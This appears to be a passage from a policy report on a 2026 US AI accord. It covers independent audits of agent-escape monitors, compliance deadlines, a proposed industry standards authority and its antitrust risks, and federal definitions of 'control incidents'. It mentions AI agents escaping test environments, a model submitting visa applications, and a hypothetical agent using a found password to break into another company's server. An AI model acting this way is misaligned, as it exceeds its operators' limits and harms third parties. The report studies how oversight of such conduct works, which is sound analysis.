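
The accord commits each company to an independent assessment of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so assessments could involve very different amounts of work and still meet the commitment.

For example, a company might use a monitor meant to stop its agents from leaving a test environment. One auditor could read the procedure, confirm that the monitor was switched on and finish within days. A second could stage 200 escape attempts and count how many the monitor caught. A third could spend weeks looking for ways out that the company had not thought of. The third audit would have had the best chance of preventing the incidents of 2026, but it would cost the most, and the company chooses and pays the auditor.

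Even a good test may not show whether the monitor worked "as intended". A monitor that caught 180 of the 200 staged escapes worked 90% of the time. Whether that was as intended depends on the company's target, and a company that never set one could call 90% a success. Financial auditors have an easier task because they compare a company's accounts with rules that the company did not write.

The National Law Review defends the accord's brevity on the grounds that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, whereas a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may last. This is a good reason to leave out test methods, but a much weaker one to leave out rules on who may audit, how auditors stay independent of their clients and whether they publish their findings, since none of these depends much on how the technology changes. The drafters could have copied such rules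 from financial auditing.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord contained no dates. A government task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton now oversees it. In mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter. The task force had already taken its first action by then, after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

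On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce the technical controls |
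| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They also come well before the compulsory audits in Illinois, which start in 2028. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to use, and each company writes its own standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

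The White House statement describes the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than the accord's wording. An auditor who checks only whether the controls work could approve a company whose model has dangers the controls do not cover, which an auditor monitoring model safety would have to look for. The companies' contracts with their auditors will probably determine which task the auditors perform, and nothing obliges the companies to publish those contracts.

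### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

A shared standard would give the auditors something to judge a company against. Two months before the accord, Hassabis called for a US body to write such standards in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokers. The federal government would oversee the new body, the industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

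The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin, and developers would share it for review up to 30 days before release. The review would cover dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and signs that an agent was deceiving people or getting around its safeguards. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

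Hassabis wanted the body to update the tests perhaps every quarter and replace any that had become too easy. It would first develop tests with the companies and later write its own secret ones. If the situation became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Like the capability test in an early version of SB 1047, the benchmark thresholds would cover capable models trained with little compute, but developers could not be sure before training whether a model would be covered.

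The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral. Amodei supported its direction but had argued in June for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration, his rivals and European officials for months. Axios published an interview with him, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), alongside the proposal. He hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

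### The planned Authority and whether it has launched

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's call of 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

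*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but turned to an industry body when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The Authority, whose name is tentative, would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

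The Authority does not appear to have launched as of early December 2026. In its 15 September statement, OpenAI described a body still in preparation. The reported name, timetable and lack of government oversight come from The Information's unnamed sources. None of the three companies appears to have published a charter, membership list or standard on the Authority's behalf.

The Authority is easy to confuse with other efforts that involve the same companies. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company contributes to Appia, which aims to make safety practices work across organisations and countries. The six signatories of the accord have separately agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. On 4 December King Charles III launched a set of principles for AI with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and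 Hassabis was the principles' best-known supporter. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

### How the Authority differs from FINRA

FINRA is a private body funded by the industry, but its authority comes from federal law. Nearly every US firm that trades securities for the public has to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

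| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Planned Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later for frontier models | No legal duty to join |
| Supervising agency | SEC | Federal oversight, agency not named | None |
| Power to punish | Can fine, suspend or expel firms and ban individuals | Could eventually keep a model off the US market | Not set out |
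| Funding | The industry | Mostly the industry | Not announced |

The Authority would therefore be private, like FINRA, but would lack the legal powers that make brokers obey FINRA. A developer that left the Authority, or never joined, could still sell its models, whereas a broker expelled by FINRA can no longer do business with the public.

In a hypothetical case, a developer would earn $50 million a week from a new model, and the Authority asks it to delay the release by four weeks to fix a fault, which would cost it $200 million. A broker in a similar position would normally obey, because it would otherwise lose its whole business. The developer would obey only if it valued the Authority's approval at more than $200 million, perhaps because large customers insisted on it or because it feared a lawsuit.

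Legal powers could come later. Congress could require developers to join, or a regulator could adopt the Authority's tests, and either would be easier if the tests already existed. The accord's sentence about future laws allows for this. But a body that starts without supervision will have chosen its staff and rules, and formed its habits, before anyone outside the industry has a say.

### Why developers might write better standards

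Developers know the most about their own models and often learn about new abilities and failures first. They can also pay for the work. Hassabis argues that the standards body needs a lot of money to attract talented staff and run large tests, and public bodies struggle with both. The EU's AI Office, for example, has few people to check models.

An industry body could also update its standards quickly. METR estimates that the length of tasks models can do doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of only about 1.3 between quarterly updates, so a three-month-old test should usually still be useful.

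The companies would also share one definition of danger, which would make their results comparable. A member that wanted to weaken the definition would have to persuade the others. If the Authority certified auditors and told them what to test, companies would also find it harder to find a lenient auditor.

### Self-interest, smaller rivals and antitrust law

But persuading the others might be easy if they all found the same limit inconvenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". The group points out that developers have backslid on their own safety commitments over the past year. It wants compulsory standards that are ultimately set by a government authority.

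Hassabis would presumably reply that the board would include independent experts and that the body would eventually write its own secret tests. TechCentral describes the proposed board as having an independent majority. These protections might work well if the companies could not remove them. In July, federal oversight would have given some assurance that they could not. Without it, the companies that pay for the Authority could presumably replace the board or cut the testing budget, so the Authority's independence would depend on a charter that nobody outside has seen.

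Smaller companies have a different worry. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. A small company that is running out of money might not survive a 30-day review that costs a large company only some revenue.

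Hassabis's proposal exempts any model below the frontier, an exemption that would cover most start-ups and universities. This removes much of the objection for companies that stay behind the leaders. A company that catches up would lose the exemption and have to pass tests that its strongest competitors helped write. Certification could also hurt exempt companies if customers treat it as a sign of quality. Open membership and published criteria would reduce both problems, but the Authority has apparently not announced either.

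Antitrust law is a further risk. US law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to delay new products could count as one even if the motive is safety. Courts usually allow competitors to write standards together, because buyers often benefit, but courts object if some companies use the process to exclude others. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the US electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled that the company was not immune from antitrust liability.

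Government supervision can give an industry body some protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. The SEC also supervises FINRA. The Authority would have no such supervisor, so the companies may have given up a legal defence.

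The risk depends on what the Authority does. A common format for incident reports hardly restricts competition, and a shared test leaves each company free to decide when to release its model. A coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis included in his proposal, restricts competition directly. The companies could avoid most of the risk by sticking to tests and reports, but they would then be unable to slow down together, which might matter most in an emergency. A law that let them coordinate under supervision would be a better solution.

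### Government guidance on incidents and best practice

US government agencies have also been writing guidance. On 16 October 2026, 17 days after the accord, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. NIST contributed through its AI centre, whose new name includes "Super Intelligence", the term that Trump had ordered the government to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

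It appeared about ten weeks after the August meeting at the White House, faster than ISO's shortest procedure. The agencies could move quickly because they did not need national votes or a consensus among companies, and they could build on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance.

The accord's definitions may be its most lasting part. According to the National Law Review, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in ordinary cybersecurity the computer system is the target of an attack.

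For example, an operator might ask an agent to fix a fault in a program, and the agent might use a stranger's password it found online to enter another company's server. That would be a control incident, even if nobody was harmed. If a firewall stopped the agent at the last moment, the event would probably be a near-miss. If the agent entered the server because a hacker had hidden an instruction on a web page, the agencies would treat the action as instructed and not count it as a control incident.

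These definitions cover the escapes of 2026 much better than California's SB 53 does. They should also age well because they do not depend on a particular test or level of ability. But the operator has to decide whether an action was "significant", and it may struggle to find out whether a hidden instruction caused it. A company that wanted to report fewer incidents could interpret both points in its own favour.

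The National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance forms. If that happens, a voluntary document written in a few weeks could influence court cases long before Congress passes a law.

The United Kingdom is planning a slower route from guidance to formal standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October, the AI Security Institute (2026) said that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices and that risks were now appearing earlier, during model development. The institute plans to work with developers and NIST's centre on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

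The 2023 white paper's proposal also started with pilot practices. The main uncertainty is how long the final step, formal standardization, would take. If the institute and the developers agreed on a practice by October 2027 and then took it through ISO's slowest track, including the initial vote, the formal standard would appear in early 2031, though ISO also has quicker routes.
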